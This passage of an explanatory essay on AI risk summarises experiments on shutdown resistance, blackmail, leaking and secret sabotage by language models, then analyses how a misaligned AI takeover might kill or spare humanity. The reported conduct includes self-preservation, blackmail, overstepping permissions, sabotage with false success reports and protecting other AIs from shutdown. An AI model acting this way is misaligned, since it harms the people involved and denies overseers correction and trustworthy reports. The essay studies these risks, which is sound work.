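In the runs where Gemini disobeyed the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. Some of the other failures were misunderstandings, in which the model interpreted accepting the shutdown as doing nothing. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in more than 500 runs. The team also tested Palisade's own clarified wording, which worked less well than theirs.

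These results count heavily against a strong drive to survive in those models, since the threat of being wiped made no difference. They don't rule out a weak one, because even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the runs cover only one situation. Google DeepMind concludes that the behaviour is better evidence of a risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own agenda.

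Thorstad adds that the original test involved no serious harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resisting shutdown when given clear instructions. That is fair, but a safety argument that relies on clear instructions holds only if every user gives them.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for an invented company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals, and that this executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the researchers had arranged the story so that nothing else seemed likely to prevent the replacement.

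The researchers ran each scenario 100 times per model. They also tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would share the company's priorities just as it did. In the other, the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans, but the company guaranteed that it would not be replaced. The misconduct tested in this second version was leaking confidential documents to a rival.

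| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

With neither pressure present, the models misbehaved in only one run, when Llama 4 Maverick leaked a document. In another scenario, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, the models could let the executive die in an emergency. Most of the ten models tested did so at least some of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent of runs.

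Clear prohibitions helped much less than in the maths test. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent and, in a version with both pressures, its leaking rate fell from 96 to 75 per cent. Ambiguity can't easily explain why a model would blackmail someone when it has just read a rule against it.

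The rates are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the scenarios to make two of its own models misbehave more often, and it removed the ethical options that the models usually preferred. It knew of no such misbehavior in a real deployment at the time.

### Survival, the task or a role?

The table suggests that different models acted for different reasons. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone merely to avoid replacement, but it almost always leaked documents to further its assigned goal, even when it wasn't going to be replaced. That looks like a drive to complete the task. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of the runs in which it had no assigned goal. Some models' reasoning included lines such as "Self-preservation is critical". In other runs, the reasoning included doubts that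 the replacement really shared the model's priorities, or an assumption that losing the model would be bad for the company. Anthropic suspects a mixture of motives.

The models may also have been playing a role. An AI with a deadline and a compromising secret about its enemy is a familiar character in fiction, and a model trained on human writing may continue the story. Anthropic tested a related idea by asking Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of cases where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was being evaluated.

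So the model's misbehaviour didn't come from thinking the test called for it, and tests may understate how badly it would behave elsewhere. But Anthropic acknowledges that the model's statements may not reflect what drove its behaviour. A model playing a threatened AI might also write that the threat was real. Even so, a blackmail email does the same damage if the model sends it while role-playing.

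A commenter on the DeepMind study objects that the argument about catastrophe requires only a drive to finish the task, not an instinct for survival. In the commenter's view, a model that resists shutdown so it can finish is reasoning as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and a clear instruction only gives it a stronger reason to comply. The commenter expects training on longer tasks to strengthen such reasoning, and doubts that developers can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

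A member of the DeepMind team replied that protecting a task a user has just assigned is different from having a general tendency to stay in operation. The tests showed a model protecting its task, and he no longer regards them as evidence of the general tendency. This matters for a takeover because a model that resists only until it has finished a set of maths problems has no reason to hold on to power afterwards. That would be less reassuring for a task with no natural end, such as running a company.

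### Newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Training Claude on conversations about ethical dilemmas reduced agentic misalignment. To the researchers' surprise, adding more varied instructions and tools that the model didn't need to its ordinary safety training also reduced it substantially.

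According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind also found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when researchers removed language stressing the importance of the goal from their instructions. Businesses hardly ever use such language.

But the same article describes experiments at the University of California in which models protected other AI models from shutdown without any such emphasis. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a history of good relations with. Neither a drive to finish the task nor a desire for its own survival explains this well. According to a later Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggest that models may be imitating the human wish to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be a problem if developers wanted to use the model to monitor other AIs.

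Lynch and colleagues looked for resistance to correction in its wider sense. In one simulation, managers had overruled an AI research assistant's objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 times secretly, for example by making the procedure ineffective and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in their combined 200 runs.

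Every model interfered openly in between 2 and 13 of its 20 runs, halting or changing the work without permission and telling the team. This is still disobedience, but people can reverse the decision, whereas secret sabotage takes away their chance to correct the system. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 runs that it might be in a test, more than any other model, but it sabotaged the work only slightly more often in those runs than in the rest. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures and developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate in another model may mean only that nobody has yet found a scenario in which it fails.

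## How would people die if a misaligned AI took control?

Suppose the first five steps of the argument have come true, and a misaligned AI holds effectively all power and is indifferent to whether people live or die. It isn't obvious why such an AI would kill anyone.

Nate Soares gives the standard answer in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An indifferent AI could kill people without setting out to, by taking the energy and matter they depend on. More of both would help it with almost any goal, and it wouldn't go out of its way to spare anyone. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, although nobody hated them. The horses that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around. He stresses that the essay covers only a truly indifferent AI, and that whether an AI would be indifferent is a separate question.

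Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, agrees in his reply that a takeover could easily kill billions of people, but he thinks Soares emphasises the wrong causes. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than such a small gain. So he expects most deaths to come from situations where sparing people would require an AI to give up much more than that.

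### Industry that ruins the habitat

People need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines need none of these. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than the more exotic causes of death.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how most people could die without anyone intending it. In their story, robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Landowners find that solar panels earn more than crops, and pollution builds up that is toxic to people but harmless to machines. People protest, but they have little money or political power, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people die, many from starvation. The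 robots in this story gain their position legally, through work and elections, whereas an AI that had already seized power could take the farmland at once.

Even an industry that caused no pollution would turn nearly all the energy it used into heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives figures we can use to estimate how much growth it would take for this heat to match the heat from the Sun. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the other 238 watts per square metre, or about 120,000 terawatts over its surface of 510 trillion square metres.

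The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts. Matching the sunlight Earth absorbs would take about a 6,000-fold increase, or 12.6 doublings. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, roughly the average since the industrial revolution, this would take about 440 years. If an AI's industry doubled its energy use every year, it would take less than 13 years.

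Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat into space to keep its temperature steady. The heat a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, measured in kelvins (K). Earth currently radiates as much as a black body at 255 K, or −18 °C. Radiating twice as much requires a temperature about 1.19 (2^(1/4)) times as high, which is 303 K, or 30 °C.

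The ground is warmer than 255 K because the greenhouse effect keeps the surface at about 288 K, or 15 °C. If the atmosphere went on trapping the same share of heat, the surface would warm by the same factor, to an average of about 342 K, or 69 °C, rather than 30 °C. People would be in serious danger long before the surface got that hot. The table applies Balbi and Lingam's formula to the danger levels they discuss.

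| Surface warming | Possible effect | Energy use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Ecosystems collapse worldwide | 10,000 TW | 9 |
| 12 °C | Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable for people | 21,000 TW | 10 |
| 42 °C | Earth starts losing its water to space | 87,000 TW | 12 |
| 54 °C | Industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight | 120,000 TW | 12.6 |

This calculation assumes that the energy comes from a source that adds new heat, such as nuclear power. Solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add only the heat from light that the ground would have reflected. By the same formula, covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C. That would be lethal, but the panels would already have replaced all farmland. To reach 12.6 doublings, an AI would need nuclear power on an enormous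 scale or energy collected in space.

The calculation also leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real warming would probably be greater. But the formula gives the temperature Earth would eventually reach, and the oceans might delay that by decades. The AI might also move its industry into space or stop growing, perhaps because its own computers needed cooling. The example shows that industry on Earth could become deadly after about ten doublings, even if it was perfectly clean, but it doesn't predict what an AI would do.

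### Sunlight, matter and living things

An AI might also kill people by taking what keeps them alive. Soares imagines it freezing Earth by surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures the Sun's output. The AI might instead take the Sun apart for its material, with the same result.

Soares argues that an AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as living things yielded more energy than it took to collect them. He is replying to people who suggest that an AI would ignore Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere. He recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day. Extra energy early on could let the AI launch its spacecraft sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would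 otherwise carry out of range.

If Soares's figure is right, burning every living thing on Earth would give the AI about ten days' worth of sunlight, and it could do this only once. Christiano considers this gain negligible compared with what the AI would lose by slowing industrial growth to keep Earth habitable. He estimates that this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a similar figure, and estimates that the delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually obtain by well under a billionth.

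This doesn't refute Soares's argument about a completely indifferent AI, which would take even a billionth, but it makes his conclusion depend on the indifference being complete. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still think that by far the most likely outcome is an AI consuming the Earth for resources and wiping out humanity in the process.

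### People who could build another AI

Soares also gives a reason an AI might kill people that doesn't depend on resources. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if people themselves could not. He thinks the first would find it easier to kill people than to monitor them all for signs of such a project, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

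A commenter on his essay disputes this, arguing that an AI with a world full of robots could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running them would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Christiano also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. The AI might not need guards if it controlled the factories that make advanced chips, since nobody can build a modern AI without those chips.

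These replies are convincing if the AI has complete control, but much less so if it has just won and still depends on data centres that people could attack. Redwood Research notes that an AI without total dominance might be more likely to keep its power by killing most people.

### War between AI systems

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with no rivals would lose little by waiting a month, because nearly everything it could use will still be there, but an AI in a race would fall behind. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect the human habitat. When it starts again, its industry will be half the size of its rival's, and it may lose the war. Even a week's pause would leave its industry about 15 per cent smaller.

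Two AIs at war might each ruin the climate or seize farmland, even if both would have preferred to leave people alone. The war would cause the damage, but most people might die of heat or hunger rather than from weapons. The AIs could avoid this damage by agreeing to protect Earth, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He attributes the disagreement to different views of how easily a single AI could gain a decisive lead, because a large enough lead would end any conflict quickly. Another commenter expects several AIs but thinks they would probably still cooperate to disempower people, and compares them to the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while conquering other peoples.

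War between machines could also kill people without any AI seeking power. Critch and Tsimerman imagine governments that hand their defence to fleets of millions of drones and program them to attack when an enemy crosses certain "red lines". One side's automatic response crosses another of its enemy's red lines, and the fighting escalates faster than leaders can stop it. Leaders who try to back down look weak to their own citizens. The drones keep fighting until almost everyone is dead. The AI systems do what governments programmed them to do, so better alignment with their operators' orders wouldn't prevent this.

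### Violence on the way to power

Many people might die before any AI had taken control. Christiano expects that relatively weak AIs might kill people to carry out threats meant to make humans back down, or because they had no other way to make sure that people couldn't stop them. AIs that failed to take control could also do great harm. Redwood Research points out that having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for instance from a pandemic.

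An AI could also have reasons to limit the killing. It might need human allies for a time, and a massacre would make them harder to keep. Redwood Research concludes that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody.

It offers rough guesses for each cause, assuming that misaligned AIs take over. The guesses allow for AIs that might care slightly about people or have some other reason to spare them. Industrial growth has about a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, the struggle for power kills about a quarter of humanity on average and has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. An AI that actively wanted to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounted to the same thing, adds about 4 per cent. Such a wish could come from training, which might give an AI strange preferences about people because they feature so heavily in it.

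Redwood Research and Christiano seem to rank the causes differently, since Christiano puts conflict between AIs first. This is partly because they classify deaths differently. Redwood Research counts a race between AIs as one reason industrial growth might kill people, whereas Christiano counts it as a form of conflict.

### RAND's study of three catastrophes

Whether any of these causes would kill literally everyone is a harder question. RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined it in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

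His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation didn't count unless the whole species died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion on each method.

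| Method | What extinction would require | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Far more destruction than existing weapons could cause | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Near-total lethality, worldwide spread, and further action against isolated survivors | Likelihood unknown, but RAND can't rule it out |
| Climate manipulation | Large-scale, concealed production of very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

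Nuclear war is the least likely of the three to kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers together have just over 12,000 warheads. The team found that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and resulting cold would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to make all the world's farmland radioactive.

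An AI that used disease would have difficulty reaching the last few people. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of a population of eight billion, 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill them some other way.

The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team judged that ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

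The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the three methods: the aim of causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

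An attacker might also combine methods, so that no single one would have to reach everybody. A small population that survived would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Control first, extinction later

The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone to win. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million people. An AI might similarly gain control with relatively few deaths, and it could then cause extinction by any means, over as long as it needed.

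Commenters on the reply complained that it gave no concrete example of a method RAND had missed. They also pointed out that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. Humanity losing control to an AI doesn't make nuclear weapons more powerful, so the finding about nuclear war still holds.

The objection is stronger against RAND's other conclusions. An AI that has already taken over controls the physical systems and no longer has to deceive anyone. RAND thought that climate manipulation on this scale had to be intentional partly because the AI would have to hide it from people. An AI in control wouldn't have to hide it, so lethal warming could be a side effect of its industry. RAND's study is good evidence that an AI would struggle to exterminate humanity while people were still running the world, but not that people could live alongside an indifferent AI that ran it for centuries.

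### Remote and scattered people

Forecasters have made a similar case for survival. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked forecasters about threats to humanity, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. An AI would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of the world's eight billion people to meet that definition. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant who said that the difficulty of killing so many was perhaps the most common argument against extinction in the tournament. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and an AI might not bother to hunt them down because they would not threaten it unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

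AISafety.info replies that this argument works for a single disaster but not for a new civilisation that keeps growing. Someone can survive a bomb by being far enough away, or a pandemic by being immune. But an AI's industry might keep expanding until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. By then it might have covered the Earth with factories, overheated it, cooled it to make computing more efficient, or taken it apart, and living on a remote island would not protect anyone from any of these.

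People with enough stored food might live through a nuclear winter, because it would eventually end. Waste heat from the AI's industry, however, would warm the whole planet for as long as that industry ran. A few people might survive in cooled shelters, but they would have to maintain the cooling indefinitely on a planet where the AI controlled the resources.

This reply assumes the AI keeps expanding on Earth and never makes an exception for people. But it might dislike change, have goals that need little industry, or build elsewhere. Redwood Research adds that if there were several AIs, one that wanted rapid growth could ruin the habitat unless the others stopped it. So living somewhere remote would probably save some people from the violence of a takeover, but it would save their descendants only if the AI's industry stopped short of ruining the planet.

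### How the AI's strength changes the danger

An AI that still depended on people couldn't kill them all and keep running for long. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that current systems need electricity from a grid that people run, and that their chips last only about five to seven years. Making new chips requires specialised firms around the world and skills that engineers learn on the job.

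An AI could learn to do all this work first. AI Impacts thinks this would be much easier to detect than hidden goals, because the AI would have to practise running power plants and chip factories. A commenter replies that the article overstates the difficulties because it contains no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view. Companies might also give AIs these jobs to save money, and then the practice wouldn't look suspicious.

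The risk of deliberate mass killing may be greatest when an AI no longer needs human workers but can't yet be sure of defeating humanity. Redwood Research expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because weaker AIs would be less confident of winning by other means.

A far stronger AI could disable weapons, take over communications and prevent resistance with little bloodshed. The greater danger to people would then come from what the AI built afterwards. If it was completely indifferent to people, they might survive only until its industry made Earth uninhabitable.

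Current AI systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But the first AI to attempt a takeover need not be overwhelmingly strong. It might act as soon as it had a reasonable chance of success, because if it waited, its developers might replace it or a rival might take over first. Such an AI would be the most likely to use violence, and it might kill a great many people and still fail. Redwood Research notes that some safety measures could reduce the deaths from failed attempts even if they couldn't prevent a takeover in the long run.

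## Would a misaligned AI leave some people alive?

An AI that had taken over might have a reason to stop its industry from ruining the planet if it cared about people a little, but not if it were completely indifferent to them. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt argue that sparing humanity would take such a tiny part of the AI's resources that a very weak motive could be enough. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reply that an AI won't give up even a tiny amount for something it doesn't want, and that it is very hard to make an AI want people to flourish, even slightly.

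### The price of sparing humanity

The main disadvantage to an AI of keeping people alive is delay. It would have to slow its industry before Earth overheated, or pause while it moved everyone into shelters. Its spacecraft would then leave slightly later, and the expansion of space would put some galaxies out of their reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that this region shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies. The share lost each year is much the same for slower spacecraft, down to about 2 per cent of the speed of light.

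We can use this figure to calculate the loss from a delay. Ord estimates that the region contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, and the table uses the lower number.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 trillionths | 500 million |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths | 17 billion |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths | 200 billion |
| 5 years | 1 billionth | 1 trillion |

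Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, equivalent to avoiding a delay of between two days and five years. He estimated that the actual delay would be closer to a month than a year, which is within that range. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks that getting people into shelters would probably take less than a month. Keeping the Earth habitable, by building more of the industry in space, would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose it less than a billionth of its resources. Christiano's guess therefore holds up, at least for a patient AI that wants the whole reachable universe.

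After that, an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. If it let them keep the Sun, it would lose one star out of at least 10^21.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought the delay might be longer, because the AI would have to choose early on between building its first industry from the Earth's material and starting more slowly on the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt answered that the AI could grow at full speed on Earth until it could build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then finish growing. People would survive in that case, though the oceans and forests might be destroyed.

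For his figure, Ord assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the leading cosmological model predicts. He notes that this isn't settled, and that the limits might not apply without acceleration.

### Concern left over from training

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that most societies would spend far more than this on things like helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too. It would have dealt with people throughout its training, and he sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, for better or worse. He could accept a 50 per cent chance that it would care, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

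*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also predicts that people could survive without regaining control. It suggests that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt to instil human values, might leave an AI with roughly the attitude we would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want to let the octopuses die out if saving them took very few resources, though we might not give them much.

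Pessimists often attribute human kindness to accidents of our history, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours in small groups. Christiano replies that if many different accidents can each produce kindness, kindness is probably not that rare. AIs also have some reasons to be kind that our ancestors lacked, since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. He adds that a tiny amount of kindness is so small a disadvantage that training would hardly select against it.

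However, we have only one example of an intelligent species, and the takeover would be evidence about the AI. An AI that cared a great deal about people would probably not have seized power from them, so one that did is likely to care less about them than a typical AI. This is a good reason to doubt that it would be generous, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, because such slight concern would rarely have stopped the takeover.

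### Bargains with people

People might also try to make a deal for their survival before any AI was strong enough to take over. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, describes one such deal, in which AIs own property. Assadi claims that AIs would then not kill or rob people, because doing so would undermine a property system extremely valuable to them.

This could prevent a takeover, but it would protect people less after one. An AI that held all power would not need courts to protect its property, and neither would a group of AIs that could make binding agreements with one another.

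Christiano describes a stranger bargain that might work even after an AI had won. In a future where people kept control, they could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believed that it had defeated humanity, and reward it with real resources if it was merciful. An AI that really had won couldn't be certain that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability that it is being tested, r the share of the universe it would get as a reward, and c the cost of mercy if its victory is real. Sparing people is worthwhile if

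qr > (1 − q)c

Suppose sparing people delays the AI by a month, so c is 17 trillionths, and the reward is a billionth of the universe. The AI should then spare people if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is more than about 1.7 per cent. If the reward is a millionth, a chance of 1 in 60,000 is enough. Christiano thinks people would gladly give up much more than a billionth of the universe to survive.

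This reasoning would affect the AI only if the AI took it seriously, and even then, somebody else might be testing it for something different. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. The wager is less helpful if there could be many gods who want different things.

### Buyers in other worlds

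An AI that spread through the universe might eventually meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, who would give it resources in exchange for living humans. Only a few of them would have to care about humans, as long as they were willing to offer more than the tiny amount of resources needed to keep people alive.

Some researchers think an AI could trade with civilisations it would never contact, which they call acausal trade. Suppose humanity loses control of its AI but a distant civilisation keeps control of its own. That civilisation might make some paperclips if it predicts that AIs that want paperclips will spare the people who built them. If the AI on Earth wanted paperclips and worked this out, it would have a reason to spare humanity. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on the fact that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will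 choose. By cooperating, an AI gains evidence that others are cooperating too, including some that might help it.

Soares says that evidential cooperation has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. Another objection is that civilisations that kept control may be too rare to trade for the survival of all those that didn't. When a commenter asked Greenblatt why he expected an AI to want people alive, he still attributed about 60 per cent of his view to some form of trade and 40 per cent to the AI's own concern for them.

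It is also unclear what the buyers would want. The same commenter argued that an AI would do best to scan people's brains and store the data, because it could sell the copies to anyone from altruists to curious zookeepers. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people would consider as bad as death. He may be right about buyers who care about people, but a collector would not have to respect the wishes of the people who were scanned.

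### Why Earth might not get its sunlight

A popular argument for optimism requires none of these motives. According to this argument, the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone and use everything else. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He calculates that Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. When the French billionaire Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, the same share of his fortune was $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss, and that an AI wouldn't spare Earth for that reason either.

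People could offer to work for the AI in exchange for the sunlight they need. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
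| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Trade saves Freedonia an hour, but seizing Sylvania's land would be better for Freedonia if that saved two. The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking what the other side has. A superintelligence could probably produce more with Earth's sunlight than people could, so it would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading for their work. Soares similarly argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

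Yudkowsky assumes in the essay that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He thinks commercial pressure will keep producing more persistent systems, because tasks like curing cancer require an AI that doesn't give up easily.

These arguments refute the claim that the solar system's size alone would protect us. They are much weaker against Christiano and Greenblatt's view that the AI might want people to live. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, and says his analogy is narrow. He adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, they wouldn't need the solar system to be large. The eight billion people now alive need about 800 gigawatts to run their bodies, less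 than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

He also points out that Arnault could give $77 to only about two billion causes, and that there are far more possible causes than that. If an AI's tiny interests were random, they would therefore be unlikely to include us. But they wouldn't be random, because people wrote most of what the AI learned from and would be living on the planet where its industry began.

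### The right kind of caring

Soares believes that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In his view, the hard part is specifying what the AI should care about, and this is no easier if the AI cares only a little.

The online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies illustrates the difficulty with an AI that has a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might:

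- grant every wish within a small budget of energy, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed;
- satisfy people's wish for revenge as readily as their wish for love;
- hold people for ever to the moral values of the 2020s, when it was trained;
- count all animals as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

The AI's other preferences could distort a preference for preserving people, so that it edited them first. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for everything it read about. They suspect that only humans do this, perhaps because of peer pressure and our tribal past.

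Christiano answered a similar argument from Soares by asking how people would treat a weaker species that could talk to them. He argued that if people tried to help and the species found the help as bad as being murdered, most people would try something else. They would only have to listen to the species, without needing a complete theory of what it wanted. Soares replied that people's wishes aren't consistent, so an AI could get their agreement at every step and still lead them somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. But he also said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to expect an AI to keep people alive and warp them than to kill them.

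Christiano has the stronger argument if the question is only whether people stay alive. An AI doesn't have to understand human flourishing to notice that people object to being killed or rewired, and most of the futures on the list above have people in them. But several of those futures would be terrible to live in, and in the first of them everyone soon dies. Soares and Yudkowsky have a stronger case that a slightly caring AI would not give people a good future.

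### A small share or a small value

An AI that cared about people in the right way might still not give them even a small share of its resources. It might compare their lives with whatever else it could do with those resources, and decide each time that something else was slightly better. Similarly, someone who likes peaches much more than apples spends all their fruit money on peaches rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples.

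A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from 8 million stars. It would kill everyone to avoid a month's delay, which would lose it at least 17 billion stars, although the commenter thought it would slow its expansion to spare people. At Ord's lower count of the stars, it would accept a delay of only about 20 minutes. If it could never leave the solar system, the same AI would spare people, because it would have only one star to gain.

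By contrast, an AI willing to spend one ten-billionth of whatever it owned on people would accept a six-month delay, no matter how many stars there were.

Greenblatt says he means this second kind of caring, which many people seem to have. He doubts that a future human civilisation would kill a planet of aliens for the material if the aliens didn't want to be turned into computers. One reply is that people only feel this way because they can't properly imagine what a billion stars are worth, and that a superintelligence wouldn't make that mistake. But people may also feel this way because they believe that killing others to take their things is wrong, however much there is to gain. An AI with even a weak version of that rule would have no need to compare lives with stars. So a lot depends on whether the AI judges only final outcomes or also what it does to reach them.

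### What would defeat a cheap mercy

Greenblatt lists several conditions under which a small motive to spare people would not be enough.

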